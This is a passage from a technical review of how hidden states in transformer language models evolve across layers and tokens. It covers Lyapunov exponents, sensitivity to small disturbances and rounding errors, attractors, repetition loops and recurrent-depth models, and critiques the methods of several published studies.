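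Di Sipio and colleagues also counted angles outside that range, which almost never occur in their null model, and treated them all as evidence of curvature. In BERT large, 527 of 2,300 angles were below 80° and 106 were above 100°. But an angle below 80° means that two steps point in more similar directions than random steps would.

These counts depend on the assumption that a random step could point anywhere in the space. If the additions varied along only about 30 main directions, roughly a third of random turns would fall outside the range. A stricter null model would replace each word's additions with those the same layers made to other words. Until someone runs such a test, the counts show only that the steps are not uniformly random, which doesn't establish that they follow a curved geometry.

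The third experiment edits the context. In "They went to the river bank yesterday", removing "river" changed the path of "bank" through BERT more than removing "yesterday" did, and the pattern held on average over 50 sets of sentences. Removing "yesterday" serves as the control, so the comparison needs no geometric null model. However, removing "river" also moves "bank" one place to the left, which changes its position vector, while removing "yesterday" does not. Some of the difference may therefore come from the change of position.

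### One study that measures both directions

*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) measured both paths in Qwen3-4B as it processed a set of English stories. The paper defines curvature as one minus the cosine, so the default is 1.5 across tokens and 1 along the layers. A token curvature of 1.3 would therefore be below its default, while a layer curvature of 1.1 would be above its default.

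At the last word of a sentence, curvature fell in both directions, and the length-to-chord ratio fell along the layers. All three rose again afterwards. He et al. conclude that the model's states follow a more direct path, both through the layers and across the tokens, when a sentence ends. They have no geometric null model, but they compare sentence endings with other words on the same axis, so the difference between the two axes' default values doesn't affect the comparison.

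Their treatment of punctuation also distorts the curvature. The state of a word is the average over all its tokens, and the last word of a sentence includes the full stop. If the states of the word and the full stop were independent, their average would have half the variance of a single state. The default cosine at that word would then be −0.5/1.5 = −0.33, which gives a curvature of 1.33 instead of 1.5. The curvature at the words on either side would be 1.58.

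He and colleagues report the same shape, with a rise just before the sentence ends, a minimum at the last word and a recovery afterwards. The two states are probably correlated in practice, which would make this artefact smaller, but the artefact could still explain at least part of the result.

The token measure also uses the step from a sentence's last word to the first word of the next sentence. The model computes the last word's state without using that next word, so the angle can't be a property of the last word alone.

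The fall along the layers is more reliable, because averaging two independent random walks doesn't change the default cosine of 0 or the default ratio of √N. The ratio could still fall if the last few steps grew relative to the others, but the curvature doesn't depend on the lengths of the steps. The full stop might also have a straighter path than an ordinary word, which would pull the average down. Words followed by a comma would be a useful comparison, since they also include punctuation but don't end a sentence.

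## Do small disturbances grow along the layers or along the tokens?

A small disturbance can grow as it passes through the layers, but the fixed number of layers limits its growth. Across tokens, it stays mostly invisible until it changes which token is chosen, and then the texts with and without the disturbance diverge immediately. Some researchers call this chaos, the term for systems that follow exact rules and stay within bounds, but in which tiny initial differences grow exponentially.

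### The Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two runs of a system start almost at the same point, with a small difference δ(0) between them. Each step multiplies the difference by the Jacobian of that step, the table of derivatives that also appears in the J-lens:

    δ(K) ≈ J(K) · ... · J(2) · J(1) · δ(0)

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the growth rate per step in the direction that the whole product stretches most:

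    Λ_K = (1/K) · log( largest stretch of J(K) · ... · J(1) )

If two steps stretch the same direction by 2 and by 8, their product stretches it by 16, and Λ is log(16)/2 = 1.39, an average factor of 4 per step. With a constant exponent of 0.1, a difference of one millionth grows to size 1 after about 138 steps. Weather forecasts have a limited range, however good the initial measurements are, because the atmosphere has a positive exponent of this kind.

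Stretching in single steps doesn't always accumulate over several steps. If one step stretches differences east–west by a factor of 4 and shrinks them north–south to a quarter, and the next step does the reverse, each step alone has an exponent of log 4. Together they leave every difference unchanged, so their joint exponent is zero.

The ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the limit of Λ_K as the number of steps goes to infinity. A forward pass stops after L layers, so this limit doesn't exist for the layer-axis trajectory, and Farid uses only the finite-time version there. The limit can be defined for two relatives of the standard transformer. The first is a theoretical model of very wide networks with random weights, in which all layers have the same statistics and the depth can go to infinity. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) studies the second, a language model that applies self-attention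 repeatedly, and reports an exponent of 0.196, or growth of about 22% per repetition.

A disturbance may have little effect on the output even when its finite-time exponent is large. If every layer only doubled the hidden state, it would double any disturbance too, and Λ would be log 2 = 0.69. But the final normalisation would cancel the doubling, so the disturbance would affect the predictions no more than it would have without the doubling. Real hidden states do get longer. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, found that their length grew by roughly 30% per layer in the first ten layers of a 40-layer Qwen model and by about 8% per layer after that.

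### A disturbance on its way through the layers

Jaca and colleagues measured the growth of small disturbances in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers. They repeated the layer measurements on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and got qualitatively the same results.

They first calculated the Jacobian of each part of a layer separately. In every layer, attention and the MLP each amplified disturbances along their most sensitive direction. The MLP also amplified disturbances when averaged over all directions, except in the first few layers.

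Normalisation works against this. It removes the part of a disturbance that points along the hidden state and divides the rest by the state's typical size. If the numbers in a hidden state have a typical size of 10, a sideways disturbance of 0.1 enters the next operation as 0.01. The residual stream meanwhile carries the original disturbance past the operation unchanged, so the result is a sum:

    δ_new = δ + J_F · δ

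J_F is the Jacobian of the normalisation and the operation together. If J_F turns a disturbance of size 1 into one of size 0.5, their sum is 1.5 when the two point in the same direction and 0.5 when they point in opposite directions. The separate measurements therefore show that attention and the MLP can amplify a disturbance, but not whether a whole layer does.

Jaca and colleagues shifted the input vector of a single token slightly in many directions and tracked the resulting difference through the layers. It grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They interpret the late decrease as the model converging on a sharper prediction. A single exponent for all the layers would hide this pattern because it averages the early growth with the late shrinkage.

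They also varied the size of the shift. In the level part of the network, the difference was proportional to the initial shift raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the shift doubled the difference. Any smooth function has a power of 1 for small enough disturbances, even one that shrinks them, so this power is not a Lyapunov exponent. The result does confirm that the shifts were small enough for the Jacobians to describe their effect. For very small shifts, the proportionality broke down because rounding errors in the model's 16-bit numbers were as large as the effect.

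Li and colleagues report a seemingly opposite pattern, in which shallow layers mostly damp disturbances and deep layers amplify them. They changed one number in a hidden state by 0.01 or by 1%, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, while the model processed the sentence "Cats are animals". They labelled each number in the next layer's hidden state "divergent" if it had changed by more than the original amount, and "convergent" otherwise.

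These labels can miss growth. If a change of 0.01 in one number changes all 5,120 numbers of the next state by 0.005 each, every label is "convergent", but the whole difference has length 0.005 · √5120 ≈ 0.36, about 36 times the original. The "divergent" labels in deep layers are more reliable, since a change of more than 0.01 in any one number makes the whole difference longer than 0.01.

The amplification in deep layers is compatible with the late shrinkage that Jaca and colleagues found. They too found that the MLP stretches most strongly near the top of the network. A disturbance that starts at the input passes through more than 20 layers before it gets there, and it may not point in the directions that the last layers amplify.

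In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the values in each layer's output to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this drop as sensitivity to initial conditions, the hallmark of chaos. However, zeroing values at every layer changes the update rule as well as the starting point, so accuracy could fall even in a system that damps every initial disturbance.

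### What training does to the layers

Farid measured Lyapunov exponents at successive stages of training in two small models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. Farid used eight prompts of 16 tokens and treated the whole row of hidden states as the state. For single layers, Farid subtracted the growth of the hidden states themselves, which avoids the doubling problem described above.

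| | Pythia-70M, start | Pythia-70M, end | Pythia-160M, start | Pythia-160M, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Training made individual layers much more expansive. In Pythia-160M, their average exponent rose from 0.59 to 2.17, which corresponds to stretching disturbances by a factor of 1.8 at the start of training and 8.8 at the end. The exponent of the whole stack rose far less, and in Pythia-70M it had nearly settled after 3% of training.

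Alignment explains the difference. It is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretch, divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's stretch. It equals 1 if each layer's most stretched output lies along the next layer's most sensitive direction, and 0 in the east–west example. In the trained Pythia-160M, the whole stack stretched its most sensitive direction by a factor of about 1,000. With perfect alignment, the same layers would have stretched it by a factor of tens of trillions.

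So the sensitivity of single layers is a poor predictor of the sensitivity of the whole forward pass. The factor of 1,000 is a worst case, since it applies to one direction out of thousands and includes the growth of the hidden states. Farid notes that the two models are small and the prompts short, and leaves open what the pattern is in larger models.

### Across tokens, the runs jump apart

For the token axis, Jaca and colleagues added a random disturbance to the prompt's input vectors and had the model generate up to 3,096 tokens with greedy decoding. They requested long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. The disturbance had a total length of 0.00035 or 0.0004, which they chose to be large enough to exceed the rounding noise but small enough to leave the first generated token unchanged. This choice favours an initial period in which both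 runs produce the same text.

They then compared the top-layer states of the disturbed and undisturbed runs, token by token. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced identical text at first, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance rose abruptly to its maximum level. The remaining 10% followed other patterns.

Exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Jaca and colleagues fitted such lines to the distance before it levelled off, but the fits were generally poor, so they also report the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until the two runs' outputs first differ.

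Some of their other distance measures rise more gradually, but these average over a stretch of text. If a distance jumps from 0 to 1 at one token and stays there, its average over the latest 16 tokens climbs in 16 equal steps. The curves based on whole sentences are even smoother, which Jaca and colleagues attribute to the same kind of averaging.

### Why exponential growth is impossible while the tokens agree

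The grid explains the quiet period. While both runs choose the same tokens, the new columns start from identical vectors, and the only difference at the bottom of the grid is the original one in the prompt. Any route from there to a new hidden state passes through at most L layers, however long the text is, so the product of Jacobians along that route has at most L factors rather than one per token.

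This leads to a limit on growth, which is derived below from the architecture and is not a published theorem. The derivation assumes that normalisation keeps the inputs to attention and the MLP within fixed bounds, and that the hidden states don't shrink towards zero, where normalisation would magnify differences without limit.

Let D(l) be the largest difference between the two runs at any position after layer l. Attention at position t computes a weighted sum of values, a(t,1)·v(1) + a(t,2)·v(2) + ..., and its output changes for two reasons:

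    change = Σ a(t,s) · (change in v(s)) + Σ (change in a(t,s)) · v(s)

The left-hand sum is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest change in any value. For the right-hand sum, the bounds on queries and keys limit the change in each score to a fixed multiple of D(l−1). Softmax then limits the total change in the weights, added up over all positions, to the largest change in a score. A longer text spreads the same total over more positions. The output of attention therefore changes by at most a fixed multiple of D(l−1), and the same holds for the MLP, which treats each position separately. With the residual stream included, some constant k satisfies

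    D(l) ≤ k · D(l−1)
    D(L) ≤ k^L · D(0)

The constant k depends on the weights but not on the number of tokens, so the difference at a single position has the same upper limit after 100 tokens as after 100,000. Over a whole row of T tokens, the length of the difference is at most √T · k^L · D(0), so sensitivity grows at most polynomially with the number of tokens.

The Lyapunov exponent per token must then go to zero as the row gets longer. With k = 2 and 28 layers, k^L is about 268 million, and the exponent can be at most 0.023 per token for a row of 1,000 tokens and 0.0024 for a row of 10,000. In an ordinary RNN, by contrast, a disturbance that grew by 5% per token would be more than 10^21 times larger after 1,000 tokens.

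The limit can still be very high, so a transformer may be extremely sensitive to its prompt. The derivation only rules out sensitivity that keeps compounding as the text gets longer. In practice, the effect of a disturbance may fade. If attention in the first layer were spread evenly, a disturbed prompt of 60 tokens would receive 10% of the attention weight after 540 generated tokens. Such fading would fit the shrinking distances that Jaca and colleagues saw.

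### What makes a token change

Under greedy decoding, a token changes when the disturbance shifts the top two logits relative to each other by more than the gap between them. Jaca and colleagues describe a disturbance that accumulates until it crosses this threshold. A disturbance of constant size would also cross it once the text reached a point where the top two tokens were nearly tied. If a constant disturbance reversed their order at one token in 500, half of all pairs of runs would diverge within about 350 tokens.

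Testing disturbances of different sizes could distinguish these explanations. If disturbances grow exponentially by 1% per token, one that starts ten times smaller would need about 230 more tokens to reach the same size. If the runs instead stay close until two candidate tokens are nearly tied, a disturbance ten times smaller would take roughly ten times as many tokens to separate them, provided that small gaps of every size between the top two tokens' scores are about equally common.

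Once the tokens differ, the disturbance is no longer small. The next columns start from the vectors of two different tokens, and the distance between them is the same whether the original disturbance was 0.0004 or a billionth of that. A Lyapunov exponent describes how small differences grow, so it can't describe this jump.

The same problem affects an exponent that Li and colleagues define for generation but do not report measuring. It compares the two runs' input vectors after m tokens, as the initial disturbance shrinks towards zero. For any fixed m, a small enough disturbance changes no token unless two tokens are exactly tied. If no token changes, the inputs still differ by exactly the original disturbance, so the exponent is zero.

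### Limiting the attention window

Jaca and colleagues also limited attention to the latest w tokens, using a disturbance of 0.0001. With w = 1, each token could attend only to itself, and the runs never diverged. When w was above 1 but still very small, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows they again never diverged, and with large windows they diverged after a delay.

They attribute the stable middle range to the prompt leaving the window. Once both runs have filled the window with the same generated tokens, attention can no longer reach the disturbed prompt directly. Information can still travel through later cached states for up to L × (w − 1) positions, according to DeLise and Cromelin's formula, which is 1,764 positions for 28 layers and a window of 64 tokens. If the runs agree on that many tokens, no trace of the disturbance remains and they stay identical.

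The grid already implies that attention carries the disturbance forward, and the experiment supports this. The experiment also counts against exponential growth, because a small disturbance in a chaotic system doesn't normally disappear completely after a fixed number of steps.

### Rounding errors as natural disturbances

Small disturbances arise in language models even when researchers don't introduce them, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups, which differed in the type and number of graphics processors and in how many requests ran together in a batch.

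The study compared three number formats. BF16, a common choice for running language models, stores 7 bits after the leading digit, FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. With BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave different answers on different setups for more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test, compared with only 2.2% with FP32. On a harder test of 30 problems, the BF16 accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups.

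The differences began where the top two tokens were nearly tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in the other. The gap between their logits shrank from about 0.125 to almost zero. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step in one logit could be enough to cause this change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that rounding rarely changes the top token when there is no near-tie.

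Yuan and colleagues write that small errors accumulate during generation. Unlike a single disturbance of the prompt, rounding adds new errors at every token, but each error can pass through at most L layers. By the derivation above, their combined effect at any position therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the text. Long answers may diverge more often simply because they contain more near-ties.

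The FP32 result also limits how fast errors could be growing. FP32 has 16 more bits than BF16, which makes its rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller. If errors grew by 1% per token, they would become 65,000 times larger in about 1,100 tokens, so answers of several thousand tokens would usually diverge in FP32 too, though later than in BF16. The figures don't rule out much slower growth.

These disturbances are less random than they seem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines, shows that a graphics processor gives identical results when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the outputs of public services vary mainly because the number of simultaneous requests changes, which changes the batch size. Jaca and colleagues could therefore get repeatable runs by keeping the setup fixed. Making different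 formats agree is harder. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) tests a method that brings their outputs closer but doesn't guarantee that they match.

### Is it chaos?

Jaca and colleagues conclude that language models show hallmarks of chaos and operate near the edge of chaos. Their evidence is the divergence, the bounded range of the hidden states, recurrence plots and the correlation dimension.

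Boundedness is weak evidence, because independent random states would stay within the same bounds. Normalisation keeps the vectors passed to the unembedding at a nearly fixed length, and the cosine distance between any two vectors is at most 2.

A recurrence plot marks every pair of times at which a trajectory is in nearly the same place. If the trajectory follows nearly the same path twice, the marks form a diagonal line. Short diagonals of varying length are typical of chaos, because similar paths soon separate. Jaca and colleagues found mostly isolated marks at the first layer and many short diagonals at the last, along with blocks where the text stayed on one subject.

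Repeated phrases would also produce short diagonals, whatever process wrote the text. Farid measured the share of marks that lie on diagonals in recurrence plots of GPT-2's top-layer states. At a temperature of 0.9, where the text was coherent but each token was sampled randomly, the median was 0.32. A simulated oscillator dominated by noise scored 0.42. Diagonals are therefore not specific to deterministic chaos. A useful comparison would be a recurrence plot of the same model reading human-written text under teacher forcing.

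The correlation dimension describes how the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on a surface, so a line has dimension 1 and a surface has dimension 2. Chaotic systems often have a dimension that isn't a whole number. Jaca and colleagues found that states from the first layer behaved much like random vectors, while those from the last layer seemed to have a dimension far below 1,536.

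The measured dimension is likely to be low because the text is short. A full context of 3,096 tokens contains about 4.8 million pairs of states. If the dimension is D, the number of pairs within a given distance of each other grows by a factor of 10^D when that distance grows tenfold, so 4.8 million pairs can't reveal a dimension above about 6.7 over a tenfold range. The same number of random vectors is a fair comparison for the first layer, but the last layer needs a null model in which neighbouring states are correlated.

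When Jaca and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, the pattern at the last layer broke down. They interpret this as noise suppressing the chaos, but repetition could also contribute to the difference, since greedy text tends to repeat itself more and repetition adds close pairs. They treat the dimension as a sign of structure, not a precise value, and warn that Lyapunov exponents need care in a system with discrete tokens. They used only one model for all their experiments across tokens.

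According to Farid's survey, Jaca and colleagues measured the divergence of nearby generations, but no one has measured the Lyapunov exponent over generated tokens for language models. Both statements can be true because two runs can diverge without doing so exponentially. The survey also cites Jones, who found positive exponents in a system that feeds a continuous vector back into the model instead of a chosen token. That system has no fixed tokens to keep the runs close, so the limit derived above doesn't apply to it.

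## Where can attractors and cycles exist?

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays in. A system can have an attractor only if it applies the same rule repeatedly, for long enough to settle. The layers of a standard transformer don't do this, because each layer has its own weights and there are at most about a hundred layers. Text generation does apply the same rule at every token, but the text it works on keeps growing. Some modified transformers remove these obstacles, so they can be used to test what the standard design lacks.

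### Fixed points, cycles and basins

The rule "square the number" leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so both are fixed points. A path that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.25, 0.06 and 0.004, approaching 0, while one that starts at 1.01 moves away from 1 and grows without limit, so only 0 is an attractor. Its basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, contains all the numbers between −1 and 1.

The rule "square the number and subtract 1" has a two-step cycle, because it turns 0 into −1 and −1 back into 0. This cycle is also an attractor. From 0.5, the path goes to −0.75, −0.44, −0.81, −0.35, −0.88 and −0.23, with alternate values approaching −1 and 0. Attractors can also be chaotic, in which case the path stays within a set of states but never repeats.

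A fixed point's multiplier is the factor by which one step changes a small distance from it. If each step squares a number, the multiplier is 0 at the fixed point 0 and 2 at the fixed point 1. A distance of 0.01 from 1 therefore becomes about 0.02 after one step. A fixed point attracts nearby paths if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. A cycle's multiplier is the factor over one full round. When the state is made of many numbers, a fixed point or cycle has many multipliers, and all of them must be smaller than 1 in size for it to attract nearby paths.

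These definitions require the same rule at every step. Suppose a system squares its number at odd steps and adds 3 at even steps. From 1, it stays at 1 if the step is odd and moves to 4 if the step is even, so returning to an earlier number doesn't necessarily start a cycle. The same problem arises when the state is incomplete, as in the drinks orders, where two contexts with the same top-layer state led to different words.

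An attractor can also be easy to miss when only a few steps are observed. With a multiplier of 0.99 per step, a distance takes 69 steps to halve, and 72% of it remains after 32 steps.

### Moving a hidden state between layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested whether the layers bring a displaced hidden state back to its usual path. They recorded the last token's hidden state before every attention and MLP operation in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, so each text gave 64 points. They then found the two directions along which these states varied most, which define a plane in the 4,096-dimensional space of hidden states.

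For the test, Fernando and Guitchounts gave the model the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the hidden state with a point from a grid on this plane, typically 10 by 10, and let the remaining layers run. After displacements at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths partly recovered and stayed closer to the undisturbed path. After displacements at layer 0, they often ended far from it, and displacements at layer 31 had the worst results. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this pattern from plots and don't give a percentage for the recovery.

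The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence against attraction. Layers are numbered from 0, so this is the last of the 32, and the state had almost no steps left to recover. Even if every layer halved the displacement, which would be strong attraction, half of it would remain at the output.

The failure at layer 0 may be due to the size of the displacement. Fernando and Guitchounts found that hidden-state values grow through the layers, and their plane is based on states from all layers together. If the grid covered the same range at each layer, its points were much further from a typical state at layer 0, relative to that state's length, than in the middle of the stack.

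Recovery in the middle layers is more interesting because the residual stream doesn't produce it automatically. If the later layers added the same vectors to the displaced state as to the original, the gap between the two would stay the same. For the gap to shrink, the layers must add something different to the displaced state.

Some of this correction may come from the context. A grid point keeps only two coordinates of a hidden state and sets everything else to its average, which erases most of the state's information about the sentence. If the experiment left the earlier positions unchanged, attention could restore that information. The path would then return because the context was the same, and with a different sentence it would go somewhere else.

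This recovery is at most "attractor-like", a term Fernando and Guitchounts use along with "pseudo-attractor". Each layer applies a different rule, so the state has no single point where it could settle, and the pass ends after 32 layers whether or not the paths have come together. They note that such large jumps may be unrealistic and suggest adding noise or swapping in hidden states from other texts. Small disturbances may behave differently. When Jaca and colleagues shifted an input vector very slightly in another model, the difference stayed level through the middle layers.

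### Do single units follow periodic orbits?

Fernando and Guitchounts also separately tracked each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, which they call units. They plotted each unit's value at the 64 points against the rate at which it was changing. The paths turned 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers. They interpret the turns as signs of unstable periodic orbits, which are cycles that nearby paths move away from.

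However, the point in a plot of this kind circles even when the value isn't periodic. It moves right across the upper half of the plot while the value rises, because the slope is positive, and left across the lower half while the value falls. Each rise followed by a fall therefore adds a clockwise turn. A unit that rose and fell irregularly about eleven times in 64 steps would give a similar count.

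The shuffled comparison probably doesn't correct for this. A count near zero suggests that each value kept its original slope when it moved, which breaks the link between the two. A stricter test would shuffle the values first and then recalculate the slopes, so the shuffled paths would turn too.

A unit returning to exactly the same value would not be a cycle, because the other 4,095 units could have different values and the next layer has different weights. Many of the plotted paths also spiral outwards. Paths near an unstable orbit can do this, but showing that such an orbit exists would require finding the closed path itself.

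Farid compiled a table of fifteen concepts from nonlinear dynamics, recording which of them researchers have proved or measured for layers, training and generation. For limit cycles over the layers, the table has only a question mark, which means that Farid found no study that tests them. Something resembling a cycle may still exist, but the definition of a limit cycle rules out a strict one over layers that all differ.

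The table lists a candidate for a fixed point over the layers. A few numbers in the hidden state are far larger than the rest and nearly the same for every input. But they could still change from layer to layer, and Farid says only that they can be read as a near fixed point.

### Repetition loops

Across tokens, the best-known candidate for a cycle is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats text such as "The ferry leaves at noon." until it reaches the length limit. Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M each continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens under greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop. The median loop length was 23 tokens in GPT-2 and 22 in Pythia.

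The text in such a run is periodic, but the complete state is not, because the context keeps growing. It contains five copies of the sentence at one point and six a little later. The number of copies affects the predictions, since each copy makes another one more likely. Farid therefore treats loops as a property of the most recent tokens, not of the full state.

The context stops growing if it has a maximum length and the software drops the oldest token at each step. Once copies of a ten-token loop fill the window, its contents repeat every ten tokens. If the software also recomputes the hidden states for each new window, greedy decoding then follows an exact cycle. With this setup, greedy decoding must eventually reach a cycle from any starting text, because the number of full contexts is finite and the same context always leads to the same next token. But that number is enormous, so the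 cycle may be long or take many steps to begin.

Farid found that the hidden states themselves approach a periodic pattern during a loop, even as the context grows. This makes sense, because one more copy of the repeated text changes little in a context that already consists mostly of copies.

Models can also repeat themselves without an exact loop. At a temperature of 0.2, the small reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B kept returning to the same step of a maths problem in slightly different words, and it ran out of its 1,024 tokens on 13 of 18 problems. In experiments that Farid cites, a model paraphrased a text repeatedly, each time starting from only the latest version, until the text alternated between two versions. The state doesn't keep growing in this setup, because each new version replaces the last.

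### Leaving a loop by chance

At temperatures above zero, a model can leave a loop by sampling a different token. Farid derives the probability of this from the softmax. If Δ is the gap between the logit of the loop's next token and that of another token, the probability of staying in the loop at one step is

    p = 1 / ( 1 + Σ exp(−Δ/T) )

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. The probability of staying for a whole cycle is the product of these values over its steps.

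Suppose a loop has ten tokens and each step has one realistic alternative, with a gap of 4. At a temperature of 0.5, exp(−4/0.5) is 0.000335, so the chance of staying in the loop for a whole cycle is (1/1.000335)^10, or 99.67%. The half-life is the number of cycles after which half the runs have left the loop. Here it is log 2 / (10 · log 1.000335), or about 207.

| Temperature | Chance of leaving per token | Chance of leaving per cycle | Half-life |
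|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.33% | 207 cycles |
| 0.7 | 0.33% | 3.2% | 21 cycles |
| 1 | 1.8% | 17% | 3.8 cycles |

The factor exp(−Δ/T) also appears in the Arrhenius law, which describes how often thermal noise carries a particle over an energy barrier. The logit gap corresponds to the height of the barrier. At low temperatures, the logarithm of the escape probability should fall linearly with 1/T, with a slope of magnitude equal to the smallest gap in the loop. For twelve GPT-2 loops, Farid found a slope of magnitude 1.05 to 1.12 times that gap.

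Farid calculated the escape probabilities from the model's stored logits with the same softmax formula, so this is not an independent test of the physical analogy. The ratios above 1 arise because alternatives with larger gaps contribute more as the temperature rises, which makes the line steeper. Farid then checked the calculation against real sampling, with 24 comparisons in each model. The measured share of runs still in the loop differed from the calculated share by at most 0.07, which is within the expected error for 128 samples.

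The example keeps the gap at 4, but real gaps grow while a loop continues. In GPT-2, the median of the smallest gap in a cycle rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With one alternative and a temperature of 0.5, the chance of leaving the loop at that step would fall from 33% to 0.9% and then to 0.07%.

Farid proves that some runs never leave the loop, whatever the temperature, if the gaps keep growing by a constant amount per cycle, and that every run eventually leaves if the gaps level off. A curve that levels off fitted best for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia-160M loops, with median final gaps of 4.2 and 3.6. These loops are therefore metastable under random sampling, like the token clusters in the particle model.

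Whether a loop seems permanent depends on the length of the text and on the model. In GPT-2, half of the runs stay in the loop for one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, but the temperature must drop to 0.40 for half to stay for 1,024 cycles. The median final gap was 3.0 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and 4.8 in the 1-billion-parameter one.

Attempts to break loops suggest that the context sustains them. At a base temperature of 0.3, 68% of GPT-2's texts ended in a loop. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began cut this to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive. Farid attributes this to the repeated phrases that remain in the context, and proposes editing the cache or adding a vector to the residual stream instead of raising the temperature.

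### Running the same layers repeatedly

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, give the layer axis the repeated rule it normally lacks. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers turn the text into vectors e, a block R of four layers runs r times, and two final layers produce the prediction:

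    s(0) = random vectors
    s(i) = R( e, s(i−1) ),   i = 1, ..., r

With 32 repetitions, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. s(i) contains the vectors at all positions, so it is a complete state as long as the text is fixed. R and e are the same at every repetition, so a fixed point is a set of vectors s* for which R(e, s*) = s*. A researcher can run more repetitions to see whether the model approaches it.

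Geiping and colleagues designed the model to reach the same steady state from any random start, a property called path independence. Each text should therefore have one fixed point whose basin includes all the starts. The block receives e at every repetition so that the result depends on the text. They trained the model with a random number of repetitions, 32 on average, so that it would also work when users ran it for longer.

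They also tried giving the block the repetition number as an input, which makes the rule change from step to step. This interfered with path independence, and the resulting models couldn't extrapolate.

A later recurrent-depth model, in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), also repeats a block with the same weights but gives it a different vector at each repetition. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make the layers an autonomous system. A state would be a fixed point of this model only if the block leaves it unchanged for every one of these vectors. The model also has a gate that favours leaving the state unchanged, so small steps between repetitions don't necessarily mean that the state is close to a fixed point.

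In the model of Geiping and colleagues, performance levelled off after fewer repetitions on general science questions than on maths problems. Levelling off is indirect evidence of convergence, because an answer can stay the same while the vectors keep moving. Geiping and colleagues also tracked the vectors and reported "orbiting" on prompts that required numerical reasoning.

A path that looks like an orbit on a plot may be spiralling into a fixed point rather than following a cycle. Suppose each repetition rotates the state by 30° around a point and reduces its distance from that point by 10%. After 32 repetitions, the state has circled the point more than twice, and its distance has fallen to 3% of the original. An attracting cycle would keep its size, and paths from inside and outside would approach it. Farid lists as an open problem whether recurrent-depth models have periodic orbits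 and whether such orbits carry out any computation.

Repeating a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model settles. In the language model that applies self-attention repeatedly, small differences kept growing.

### Feeding back a vector instead of a token

Across tokens, choosing a single token interrupts the continuous path from one hidden state to the next. Coconut, a method by Hao and colleagues, avoids this by feeding a hidden state back as the next input during reasoning. A small difference in the last layer at one position can then pass through all the layers again at the next position, so the earlier limit on its growth doesn't apply.

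*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* groups Coconut with methods that add computation along the token axis, because each step has a fixed depth and lengthens the context. Coconut's complete state therefore includes a growing cache, so the vector it feeds back could repeat without the complete state repeating.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a loop whose context doesn't grow. It feeds back the expected embedding, which is the average of all the tokens' input vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If "noon" has the vector 1 and a probability of 75%, and "night" has the vector −1 and a probability of 25%, the next input is 0.5. A method called Soft Thinking does nearly the same with a growing context. Jones instead fixed the prompt and left room for one vector after it, which each step overwrites:

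    x(n+1) = Σ p_i( x(n) ) · e_i

Here e_i is the input vector of token i, and p_i is its predicted probability. The rule never changes, and x is a complete state. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the main model in the study, x has 896 numbers. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the hidden states at a middle layer.

The derivative of the rule helps to explain when small differences grow:

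    change in x(n+1) ≈ (1/T) · C · J · change in x(n)

J is the Jacobian from the input vector to the final hidden state. C measures how much the tokens' input vectors vary under the predicted probabilities. In the two-token example, C is 4p(1−p), where p is the probability of "noon". It equals 1 when the tokens are equally likely, 0.36 when "noon" has a probability of 90%, and 0.04 at 99%. The feedback therefore amplifies differences most when the probability is spread over several tokens.

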